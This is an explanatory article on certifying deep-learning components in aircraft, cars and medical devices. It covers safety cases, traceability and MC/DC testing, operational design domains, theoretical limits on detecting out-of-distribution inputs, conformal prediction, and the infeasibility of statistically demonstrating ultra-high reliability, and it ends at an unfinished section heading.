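# Certifying Deep-Learning Components for Safety: Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Behaviour

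## Safety arguments and the difficulty deep learning poses for them

Safety certification is an authority's formal approval of a product, such as an aircraft, a road vehicle or a medical device, after its maker has argued, with evidence, that it is acceptably safe. Some of these products now contain a deep-learning component, a part whose behaviour comes from a trained neural network. A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Engineers use networks for tasks like recognising pedestrians or traffic signs, where handwritten rules do much worse. Such components are hard to certify because nobody can tell from the weights why a network produces a given output, and because its outputs are hard to predict for inputs unlike its training examples.

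### Hazards, requirements and safety cases

A hazard is a state of a system that could lead to harm, such as an automated car approaching a stop sign without slowing. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual steps of safety engineering. Engineers identify the hazards, estimate how likely and severe each one is, choose measures against it, and write safety requirements, which state what the system must do or avoid and how reliably. After building the system, they verify that it meets the requirements and validate that it is fit for its purpose.

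Requirements for a component follow from those for the whole system. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes this process for learned components. Engineers work out how the component could contribute to each hazard and set its requirements accordingly. If a car must stop at stop signs, its sign detector might have to find, say, 999 out of 1,000 of them from 60 metres away.

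A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Kelly (2011), in *Safety Cases*, traces the practice to serious accidents, including those at the Windscale nuclear site, on the Piper Alpha oil platform and on the railway at Clapham. These industries already had safety standards, but the standards were often prescriptive codes, and an operator could claim safety by complying with them. According to Kelly, the industries lacked a thorough examination of safety that the operator had to present to a regulator.

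Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides an assurance case into a claim, the evidence, and an argument that the evidence is enough to support the claim. Ideally, engineers would consider every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong. Both lists may be infinite, and engineers have limited resources, so Rushby treats the argument as inductive. Each step should strongly justify its conclusion but can't be expected to prove it.

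Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a way of drawing a safety argument. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), is its current definition. A rectangle contains a claim, called a "goal". A circle, called a "solution", refers to an item of evidence. A parallelogram, called a "strategy", contains the reasoning that leads from a goal to the smaller goals beneath it. Context boxes at the side limit where a claim applies. Ovals, also at the side, contain justifications (marked J) or assumptions (marked A), and the assumptions are deliberately left unsupported. A solid arrowhead means "supported by" and a hollow one means "in the context of". No chain of arrows may lead from a goal back to itself.

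A diagram for the sign detector might start with the goal "The detector is acceptably safe in this car" and a context box that names European roads. A strategy, "argue over each hazard", would lead to one goal per hazard, with the assumption that the engineers have found all credible hazards noted beside it. An arrow would connect the goal about missed stop signs to a circle with a test report. This arrow represents the claim that the report is enough to establish the goal. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that drawing the arrow does not make that claim true. With deep-learning components, this is the most disputed claim in the diagram.

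### How conventional software earns approval

Developers have decades of practice in making safety arguments for ordinary software. Aviation developers follow DO-178C, a set of guidelines with 71 objectives for the most critical software. Makers of industrial control systems use IEC 61508, a general standard for programmable safety systems, and car makers use ISO 26262. The details differ, but traceability is central to all three. Developers break the system requirements down into high-level and then low-level software requirements, and write code to meet them. A reviewer can trace any requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

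*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the testing half of the scheme for the edition that preceded DO-178C. Testers write their tests from the requirements, never from the code, and then measure how much of the code the tests ran. They do this because such tests can show that intended functions work but not that the program contains no unintended ones. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

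The required test coverage depends on how much harm a failure could do. At levels A to C, tests must run every statement. At levels A and B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. For the decision "A or B", one test with A true and B false and another with both false are enough. But code that checked only A by mistake would pass the same two tests. Level A software therefore needs modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. This adds a third test, with A false and B true, which the faulty code would fail. For a decision with *n* inputs, MC/DC generally takes at least *n* + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2^*n*. Hayhurst and colleagues set an exercise with 36 inputs, for which MC/DC takes at least 37 tests. Trying every combination would take about 69 billion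 tests, or about 22 years at 100 tests a second. In its software handbook, NASA treats MC/DC as the minimum for safety-critical decisions in spacecraft.

None of this proves the software correct. Hayhurst and colleagues concede that any conclusion about software quality is risky unless every possible input has been tested, and Rushby points out that DO-178C gives no explicit rationale for its methods. The best support for the standard is its record. According to Rushby, as of 2015 no serious airplane incident had originated in faulty software, though some began with faulty requirements that the software then carried out. The scheme might still work on untested inputs because programmers write each line for a purpose and other people can read it. An engineer who knows that "A or B" is in the program knows what it will do with values that no test contained.

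### What fails when the program is a network

*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) gave an early account of how safety arguments break down for neural networks, and its main points still stand. The first difficulty is tracing requirements to code. A network that finds stop signs contains no line of code for stop signs. Its code multiplies and adds in much the same way whatever the task, and everything specific to stop signs is spread across the weights. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), from the aviation company Xwing, makes the same observation that the trained parameters matter at least as much as the code, and that nobody can understand them directly as mathematics.

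Test coverage also provides little evidence that a neural network is safe. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a neuron that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, which amounts to an if-then-else statement. Cheng and colleagues concluded that modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is intractable for such networks because the number of possible branchings grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With a smooth function such as the arctangent, there are no branches, so a single test satisfies the criterion. The claim of intractability seems too strong under the literal definition of MC/DC, since each ReLU is a decision with one condition and needs to be tested only once on and once off, not in every combination with other neurons. But a modest set of images might then achieve full coverage without showing whether the network recognises stop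 signs.

Later authors looked for ways around this problem. *Runway Sign Classifier (2023)*, a study of an airborne network that reads airport signs, goes through the DO-178C objectives and treats the trained network as the low-level requirements and architecture, so that the code implementing the network can be traced to them. The study must still show that the network meets the high-level requirement to read signs correctly, and for this it relies on testing. It omits structural coverage, which it considers unrepresentative. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks (2018)* instead proposes tracing the high-level requirements to the training data. A reviewer, whose remarks the paper prints in an appendix, objected that such a trace gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil the requirements. That seems right, since the trace can show that the data included stop signs in the rain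 but not that the network handles them correctly.

More fundamentally, deep learning changes the requirement itself. It is unclear how one would write down, in terms of pixels, that an image contains a car. In practice, according to a National Academies committee, the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every possible input. The gaps are filled by an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between training examples should get an answer between theirs. The committee adds that some learning algorithms have trouble meeting this assumption.

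Cheng and colleagues trained several networks of different sizes on the same motorway data to suggest manoeuvres for a car. They had first checked that the data contained no examples of a dangerous manoeuvre, swerving left when another vehicle was there. They then computed the largest leftward velocity that each network could suggest in that situation. Where the computation finished, the maximum ranged from about 0.5 to 2.1 metres per second, and to the researchers' surprise, not every network met the safety property. The experiment covered only tiny networks and one task, but in it, excluding the dangerous manoeuvre from the training data did not ensure that every network would be safe in that situation.

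If data take the place of requirements, somebody has to validate the data. Hodge and colleagues say the data should cover all the intended conditions, contain nothing from outside them, be free of distortions from collection and processing, and be suitably balanced between and within classes. The National Academies want designers to specify how much data a component needs and along which dimensions the examples must vary. Both demands assume that somebody can define the intended conditions.

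### The operational design domain and the kinds of shift

The operational design domain (ODD) is the engineers' description of where, when and in what circumstances a system or component should work. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), from a German competence cluster for transport safety, gives the example of an automated driving function for motorways without roadworks. Because roadworks are outside its ODD, the function must detect them early enough for the driver to take over.

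An operational design domain (ODD) is specified in words or parameters, and it need not coincide with the probability distribution of the training data. An input is in-distribution if it comes from that distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. An OOD input may lie inside or outside the ODD.

Distributions also change over time. For an input *x* with correct label *y*, *p(x)* is how often the input occurs, and *p(y|x)* is the probability of each label given the input. Hodge and colleagues distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift, which they divide into label shift and concept shift.

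| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | *p(x)*, the mix of inputs | *p(y\|x)* | A vision model trained on daytime images runs at night |
| Semantic: labels | *p(y)*, the mix of classes | *p(x\|y)* | A new type of road sign comes into use |
| Semantic: concepts | *p(y\|x)*, the meaning of an input | *p(x)* | Doctors redefine which scans count as diseased |

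A new class can be treated as the limiting case of label shift in which *p(y)* rises from zero. Distribution shifts can have mundane causes, such as a blurred camera image, a software module that assumes Celsius when the system uses Fahrenheit, fog thicker than the designers expected, or an owner shipping a car designed for American roads to Britain.

Hodge and colleagues draw the relation between the ODD and the model as nested regions. The outermost region, W, contains everything the system could encounter. C, the ODD, lies inside W and is the region for which the maker must provide assurance. M, the part of the ODD that the trained model represents, lies inside C. M does not fill C because the data never cover the whole domain. M also has holes, which they label B, where the model's structure or training is flawed.

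Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign falls outside C because no one promised that the detector would handle it, but the car still has to detect that it has left its domain. A rare European sign falls inside C but outside M, because it appears in only a few training images. B includes signs that the model failed to learn because the developers had tuned the training for the best overall score.

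Hodge and colleagues count both the rare sign and the unlearned sign as OOD with respect to the model. On the stricter definition, where OOD depends only on the training distribution, the unlearned sign is in-distribution and the network is simply wrong about it. The rare sign is a borderline case, since a few images of it did come from that distribution. The distinction matters for evidence because different methods are likely to catch each sign. Ordinary testing can find the unlearned sign if the test set contains enough examples and the testers look beyond average performance, but a mechanism that compares new inputs with the training data may well fail to flag it. That mechanism is more likely to flag the rare sign, which ordinary testing may miss because the test set probably has as few examples as the training set had.

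### The central argument in steps

The difficulty can now take the form of an argument.

1. Approval needs a claim about inputs that nobody has seen yet. The car will spend its working life among scenes that no test contained.
2. Tests cover only some inputs. The possible images from a single camera far outnumber any test set, before anyone combines them with readings from other sensors.
3. To extend the claim from tested to untested inputs, the maker needs either a known distribution or an understanding of the mechanism. If the distribution of future inputs is known, the tests can serve as a sample from it, and statistics give a bound on the error rate. If engineers understand the mechanism, they can work out what the component will do with an input that nobody has tried.
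4. In an open environment the maker often does not know the distribution. New vehicles, objects and diseases turn up, and the National Academies stress that they turn up even while the system stays inside its operating domain.
5. For a deep network the maker often has no sufficient understanding of the mechanism either.
6. For a deep-learning component in an open environment, then, good test results often leave the claim about unseen inputs without adequate support.

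The fourth step is the OOD premise, and the fifth is the explainability premise. Either can hold without the other. A network that sorts parts on an enclosed production line, under fixed lighting, may be opaque and still have a well-known distribution of inputs. A short program of legible rules may face many unexpected situations on a street, yet an engineer can tell in advance what it will do in each of them, including where it will go wrong. Writers on assurance nonetheless tend to list the two premises side by side. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems (2025)* has one heading for unpredictability and another for lack of explainability, while EASA, the European aviation safety agency, which is now drafting rules for learned components, names limits in predictability and explainability together.

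Understanding how a component works could make up for not knowing the distribution of its inputs, and vice versa. Hayhurst and colleagues remark that statistical quality assurance works well for physical devices but not for software. Conventional software can do without it because people can read the program. People cannot read a deep network, so its developers rely on statistics, but an open environment lacks the stable distribution that statistical assurance requires.

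Both premises also bear on which unfamiliar inputs are dangerous. The National Academies mention a classifier for bears and dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A bear on grass is a hard case for that network, while a bear of unusual size in the snow may not be, and nobody could know this without finding out what the network was using. The committee therefore wants tests and explanations that can expose such shortcuts. But an explanation helps with step 5 only if it also holds for untested images, and explaining why the network was right about a tested image doesn't establish that. Much of the demand for explainability has other aims. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* presents it chiefly as a way to support operators' trust and diagnose failures, and one can want explanations for those purposes without expecting them to predict behaviour on new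 inputs.

The third step is probably the most open to challenge, because an engineer has alternatives to extending the claim about the network. One is to shrink the ODD. Industrial robots and warehouse vehicles work in fairly predictable places, where the OOD premise is much weaker. Another is to add safeguards around the network, chiefly a runtime monitor, which checks the component in use and rejects inputs or outputs it classifies as unsafe. The claim then becomes the more modest one that the monitor will usually raise an alarm when the network errs.

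That modest claim also needs evidence about the same unseen inputs. SafeTRANS notes that networks tend to be overconfident on OOD inputs, so a network's own confidence is a poor way to detect them. A separate detector may itself be a learned component, and the National Academies explain why it can miss new kinds of objects. A network learns to represent only the features its training task required, so it will not distinguish a new kind of object from familiar ones if they differ only in other features. Formal results also limit what any detector can guarantee without assumptions about future inputs. Engineers can hold back some known novelties and measure how many the detector catches, but the result is valid only if those novelties are representative of future ones. The committee states that nobody can check this before deployment, so a GSN diagram would have to include it as an assumption.

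## Theoretical limits on guarantees for unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can extend test results to unfamiliar inputs only if they assume something about those inputs. Researchers in learning theory, the study of what an algorithm can infer from a finite sample, have worked out how much engineers must assume. Most of their results are discouraging, but each holds only under certain conditions, which a manufacturer can sometimes avoid by restricting where the component operates.

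### Error rates in a new domain

Suppose a maker has tested a sign classifier on daytime images and wants to know how often it will err at night. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error rate in a new domain, for classifiers that choose between two labels. By a domain they mean a distribution of inputs together with a rule that gives each input its correct label. With high probability,

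error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + ½*d* + *s* + *λ*.

Ordinary tests measure the error in the old domain. The divergence *d* measures how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers can differ between the old domain and the new one. It is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of classifiers in the family that the training procedure searches, so it lies between 0 and 2. For example, if two networks in this family agree on every daytime image but disagree on half of the night images, *d* is at least 1, and the daytime tests give no reason to prefer either network.

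Engineers can estimate *d* without any labels by training another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and converting its error rates into a number. If it gets 10% of the day images and 10% of the night images wrong, the formula gives 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6. This is a lower estimate of *d*, and half of it adds 0.8 to the bound. A network that can read signs can probably tell night from day, so the maker's guarantee would allow errors on more than 80% of night images.

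The term *s* accounts for the error in estimating *d* from a finite sample. It shrinks as the sample grows and rises with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon product reviews, treating each type of product as a domain. They used linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601 and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews per domain. With 5,000 reviews from each domain, *s* is almost 10, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews from each. The researchers did not treat the bound as a numerical prediction, but they found that a simplified version had much the same shape as the measured errors, and that the estimated distance between two domains correlated with the loss from training in one and testing in the other.

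The last term, *λ*, is the combined error of the best joint classifier, the one whose errors in the two domains have the smallest sum. In the new domain, the maker's classifier can err only where the best joint classifier errs or where the two disagree. Their disagreement there exceeds their disagreement in the old domain by at most ½*d*, and in the old domain they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these limits gives the bound.

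If the images stayed the same but every correct label flipped, a perfect classifier would become wrong about everything. The divergence would be 0, and no quantity of unlabelled images would reveal the change. Only *λ* would change, rising to 1, because any classifier's errors in the two domains would add up to 1. Estimating *λ* requires labels from the new domain, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that a maker with enough of those would not need to carry over the old classifier.

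Stop signs mean the same at night, so it is reasonable to treat this as covariate shift and expect a small *λ*, provided the family contains a classifier that works in both conditions. But a family flexible enough to contain one also tends to have a larger *d* and a larger *s*, so assuming covariate shift doesn't by itself produce a useful number. The bound also needs a sample from the new domain, so it is relevant to a maker who plans to sell an American car in Britain, but not to conditions that nobody has thought of.

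### Learning to detect OOD inputs

If the maker cannot establish the error rate in new conditions, it might settle for a monitor that recognises OOD inputs and rejects them. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when an algorithm can learn to do this from in-distribution examples alone. Their definition starts with a set of possible worlds, each with its own in-distribution and OOD inputs. Detection is "learnable" for that set if some algorithm, given enough examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available classifier in every world, at a rate that can be stated beforehand. It must do so whatever share of future inputs is OOD, since the training data carry no information about that share.

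This fails when the two distributions overlap. Suppose each input is a single number, with in-distribution inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and OOD inputs spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. An input between 0.5 and 1 could come from either distribution, and no monitor can tell which. If 1% of future inputs are OOD, the monitor should accept everything in the overlap, which gives an error rate of 0.5%. If 99% are OOD, it should reject everything there, which also gives an error rate of 0.5%. A single monitor can't do both, and the maker can't tell from the training data which to choose.

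The general proof, due to Fang and colleagues, has the same structure. A fixed classifier's error rate changes linearly with the share of OOD inputs. Zero error is possible when there are no OOD inputs, by accepting everything, and when all inputs are OOD, by rejecting everything. A learner that comes close to zero error in both cases must therefore come close to it for every mix in between, which is impossible when familiar and OOD inputs overlap, because some errors are then unavoidable. Such overlap can occur in ordinary conditions. For example, under enough snow, a familiar sign and an unfamiliar one may produce the same image.

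Detection is therefore not learnable over all distributions. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same group, reaches similar conclusions about AUC, the probability that a random in-distribution input gets a higher score than a random out-of-distribution one. So the maker can't avoid the difficulty by requiring only that the detector rank inputs well.

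Fang and colleagues proved that, for fully connected networks, even detection without overlap is learnable by a suitably large network if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256^10,000 possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, and the theorem does not show that any feasible training set would be large enough.

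The more useful positive results limit which distributions can occur. One condition is compatibility: for each in-distribution, a single classifier must be nearly the best both on familiar inputs and on every kind of OOD input that might accompany them. Another is "far-OOD" detection, in which familiar and OOD inputs always lie some minimum distance apart, as photographs of objects and images of handwritten digits do. In 2024, Fang and colleagues still described the feasibility of near-OOD detection, where OOD inputs resemble familiar ones, as an open question.

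Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended these results to a weaker kind of success, "non-uniform" learnability, in which the algorithm still reaches any requested accuracy but the amount of data it needs can't be known in advance. They proved that ruling out overlap doesn't guarantee even this. Their counterexample, which also refutes a conjecture by Fang's group, uses classifiers that accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. However many examples the learner collects, infinitely many candidates for the excluded number remain.

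They also calculated that if a share *α* of inputs is OOD, then for every learning rule there are cases where in-distribution and OOD inputs do not overlap, yet the rule's expected error is at least about *α*(1 − *α*). With 10% OOD inputs, this bound is 9%, while a monitor that never rejects anything has an error rate of 10%.

With further assumptions the picture improves. In this table, "familiar" inputs are those from the training distribution.

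| Assumption | Learnable with enough data? | Amount of data known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and OOD inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| They lie more than a known distance apart | Yes | Only if the familiar inputs fit in a region of known size |
| No overlap, and the density of one kind changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Only if the familiar inputs fit in a region of known size |
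| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | No, with two or more features | No |
| The same, and the familiar inputs have a probability density | Yes | No, with two or more features |

The third row is new and covers some near-OOD cases. If the density of OOD inputs can't change abruptly, few of them can lie very close to familiar ones, so the learner can accept a small neighbourhood around each training example.

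Not knowing in advance how much data is needed may make data collection long, but it does not risk a false guarantee, because the algorithm stops only once it has enough. The assumptions are a bigger problem for a safety case. The method for the second row accepts every input within the known distance of a training example, so it will also accept OOD inputs if the true gap is smaller than assumed. The method needs an example near almost everything it should accept. If that takes ten examples for one feature, it takes about 100 for two features and 10 billion for ten, unless real inputs fill only a small part of the space.

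Engineers can reduce the number of features by measuring distance inside the network instead of between pixels. Garov and Chaudhuri note that familiar and unfamiliar inputs often separate in the internal representation of a suitably trained network. But if two inputs differ only in features the network never learned to represent, it maps them to the same point and so creates the overlap itself.

### Confidence far from the training data

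A simpler monitor would use the network's own confidence and reject any input for which that confidence is low. Classifiers usually compute confidence with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each class's score and divides each result by their sum. If two classes have scores 2*x* and −*x* for an input *x*, the confidence in the first class is 1/(1 + *e*^(−3*x*)). This is about 0.95 at *x* = 1, and at *x* = 10 it falls short of 1 by less than one part in ten trillion. The calculation does not use the true class. If all the training examples lay between −1 and 1, the classifier would be more confident on every input outside that range than on any training example.

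*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks generally approach full confidence in one class as an input moves away from the origin in a straight line. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. The line must eventually enter a region and stay there, because there are finitely many regions and a straight line cannot re-enter a convex region after leaving it. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate. The lead of the class with the highest rate grows without limit, so its confidence approaches 1.

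The theorem applies only to piecewise linear networks, which can include leaky ReLUs, convolutions and the usual kinds of pooling. It also requires that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in the outer region. Identical slopes would be a strange result of normal training. The theorem holds for almost every direction. Most importantly, it requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded.

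The same technique still worked on images, however. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 8.1. After they forced the results back into the valid pixel range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them.

Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all scores by a constant, only moves the problem to more distant inputs. With a constant of 10, the confidence in the example above is 0.57 at *x* = 1 but returns to 0.95 at *x* = 10. Radial basis function networks avoid this because their scores depend on the distance to each training example and approach zero far from all of them, which makes the predicted class probabilities equal. Hein and colleagues considered it an important open problem to prove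 the same property for a family of neural networks.

Their own repairs change the training. The simpler one adds noise images and trains the network to give every class equal confidence on them. The stronger one, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), searches near each noise image for the variant on which the network is most confident and trains on that instead. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, ACET left the test error about the same and cut the average confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. The average confidence fell from 80% to 26% on images of house numbers, but stayed at 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100, which contains other classes of object in a similar style.

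ACET doesn't contradict the theorem either. The CIFAR-10 network still became 99.9% confident once the scaling factor reached a median of 45.3, and ACET did not change the factor at all for a network trained on CIFAR-100. ACET therefore works best against inputs that look nothing like the training data, but a car is more likely to meet unfamiliar objects photographed in a familiar way.

### Why a density model can prefer the wrong images

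A seemingly more direct approach is for the monitor to reject inputs that a density model estimates to be improbable under the training distribution. But Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that such models can assign higher likelihood to OOD images than to images like those in the training set. Hein and colleagues cited such findings as their reason for not using a generative model in their repair.

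Even a perfect model can assign higher likelihood to OOD images than to genuine ones. Suppose an image has 3,072 values, as a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels does, and each value comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The image with the highest density is a uniform grey, with all values at 0. It will practically never occur, because density is probability per unit of volume and there is hardly any volume near that point. If the values in OOD images have the same mean but half the standard deviation, their log-likelihood under the perfect model is on average 1,152 units higher than that of genuine images. A monitor that rejects images with low likelihood would therefore accept these OOD images.

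Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath doubted that this explains the failures in practice (*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, 2021). Fang and colleagues report that Zhang's group found it implausible that the relevant OOD images lie where the true density is high, and argued that very small errors in estimating the density are enough to cause the failures.

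A model can fit its training images almost perfectly and still assign much higher likelihood to strange ones. If a model is perfect except that it assigns a thousandth of its probability to one narrow type of strange image, its average log-likelihood on training images drops by only 0.001, which would be hard to notice. If a perfect model of the strange images alone would give them log-likelihoods 1,000 units above those of the training images, the flawed model still places them about 993 units above.

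The remedy depends on which of these explanations is correct. A monitor that also rejects unusually high likelihoods would catch the dull grey images, but it would miss a strange image that received an ordinary likelihood through estimation error. Under either explanation, a safety case can't treat high likelihood as evidence that an input is familiar.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any network. The component outputs a set of labels instead of one, and the set is guaranteed to contain the correct label with a probability the maker chooses, say 99%. The maker sets aside 999 labelled examples that were not used in training. Each example gets a score for how badly the network did on it, such as 1 minus the confidence it gave to the correct label. The 990th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new input, the set includes every label whose score, calculated as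 if that label were correct, is no higher than the threshold.

If the new example comes from the same source as the 999, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least a 990 in 1,000 chance of staying within the threshold. This holds even if the network is terrible, though the sets would then contain many labels.

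The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the joint probability of the 1,000 examples does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but examples collected in summer followed by an input in winter generally are not. If only the mix of inputs has changed, and the maker knows how much more or less common each kind has become, weighting the scores accordingly restores the guarantee. The guarantee cannot be restored for an object of a new class, because the component cannot output its correct label.

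The 99% is also an average over all inputs. If one image in 100 shows fog, the set could omit the correct label for every foggy image without violating the guarantee.

A monitor can use the same ranking, with a score for how unusual each input looks. This limits false alarms on exchangeable inputs to 1%, but does not limit how many OOD inputs the monitor accepts. The maker can establish the false-alarm rate from in-distribution data, but needs an assumption about OOD inputs to establish the miss rate, much as in the learnability theorems.

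### What a restricted domain changes

Each impossibility theorem for detection assumes a set of possible worlds and shows that every algorithm fails in at least one of them. The theorem may not apply if a maker can justify assuming a smaller set. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that detectors succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have properties that make detection easier. They may well be right, but a good benchmark result does not show that a particular road has those properties.

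Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, approaches the problem by restriction. His example is a network that takes a camera image and estimates an aircraft's sideways offset from the runway centre line and its angle to that line. He calls these two numbers the content of the image and separates them from its style, such as the time of day and which runway it is.

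In a case like this, several of the theoretical obstacles become manageable. The runway limits the offset and the angle. Pixel values are bounded, and a range check can bound other sensor readings, so inputs can't grow without limit as they do in the theorem on ReLU networks. If the approval names ten runways, engineers can collect labelled images at all ten and measure the error there instead of estimating *λ*. Valentin also proposes withholding random combinations of features from training and testing the network on them. He asks whether an unseen combination of familiar features should count as OOD if the network handles it well.

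The value of restricting the operational design domain (ODD) depends on which restrictions can be checked during operation. A clock, a light sensor and satellite navigation can confirm the time, the brightness and the runway without relying on the network. No comparable instrument can confirm that the image contains nothing unfamiliar, such as spilled cargo or a new kind of marking. Images with such content lie inside the ODD but outside the training distribution, so an ODD check accepts them.

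A maker can still reason about unfamiliar inputs if their share has a known upper limit. Suppose that at most 5% of inputs are unfamiliar and the rest are exchangeable with the calibration examples. A prediction set with 99% coverage on the rest will contain the correct label in at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, of all cases, even if it misses the label for every unfamiliar input. The maker needs separate evidence that the 5% limit holds in real operation.

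The restriction must also exclude some conditions. Hodge and colleagues note that for level 5 autonomy, where a car can drive itself anywhere, the ODD is the whole world. The maker of such a car therefore cannot rely on a smaller set of conditions.

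## Statistical testing and records of failure-free operation

Engineers can put an upper limit on a network's failure rate without understanding how it works inside, if future inputs will come from the same distribution as the tests. To do this, they need a long enough run of tests without a failure. The rarer failures must be, the longer the run has to be, and for some safety requirements it would be too long to carry out.

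### How many successes support a failure rate

Suppose a detector misses a share *p* of stop signs and each test is an independent trial. The detector passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *p*, engineers choose *n* so that a detector with a miss rate of exactly *p* would pass every test only 5% of the time:

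(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. To show with 95% confidence that a detector finds at least 999 out of 1,000 signs, a test needs 2,995 successes in a row. For 99% confidence, the test needs about 4.6/*p*. If the plan allows one miss, 95% confidence takes about 4.7/*p* trials.

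The 95% means that a detector falling short of the requirement would pass the tests at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a particular detector meets the requirement, which also depends on how plausible that was before the tests.

An advantage of this method is that nobody has to identify unfamiliar inputs beforehand. If the test images are a random sample from real use, strange signs appear in them as often as they will on the road. Suppose the detector always misses a type of sign that makes up one in 100,000 signs. A sample of 2,995 images will probably not contain it, but such signs add only 0.00001 to the miss rate, so they hardly affect the claim of 1 in 1,000. The engineers still won't know which signs the detector misses, or whether those signs are at the most dangerous junctions.

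The trials must also be independent. A camera that takes ten images a second records the same sign many times as the car approaches, so 3,000 frames showing 20 signs are closer to 20 independent trials than to 3,000.

### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, the same reasoning gives 3/*λ* hours of failure-free testing, where *λ* is the failure rate per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the best-known aviation requirement, which is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours and formally excludes software faults. The requirement is less extreme than it looks, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a working life of 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. Showing with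 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still mean an expected wait of 114 years for the first failure.

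They also considered whether developers could save time by repairing the program after each failure and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would be enough, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Statistical testing is much easier for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target drops to 16 days. An emergency shutdown system might receive inputs almost that rarely, but a network that processes camera images receives ten a second.

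In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument and accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment and the oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct, can be trusted. For a vision network, the simulated scenes must also contain strange objects as often as real roads do, but designers can only include objects they have thought of.

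Littlewood and Strigini also objected to being credited with a fixed limit on what testing can establish, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its maker can afford to collect. If other safeguards catch most of its errors, a deep-learning component may have a much less strict reliability target than the whole aircraft or car, and direct testing is then feasible.

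### Deaths per mile

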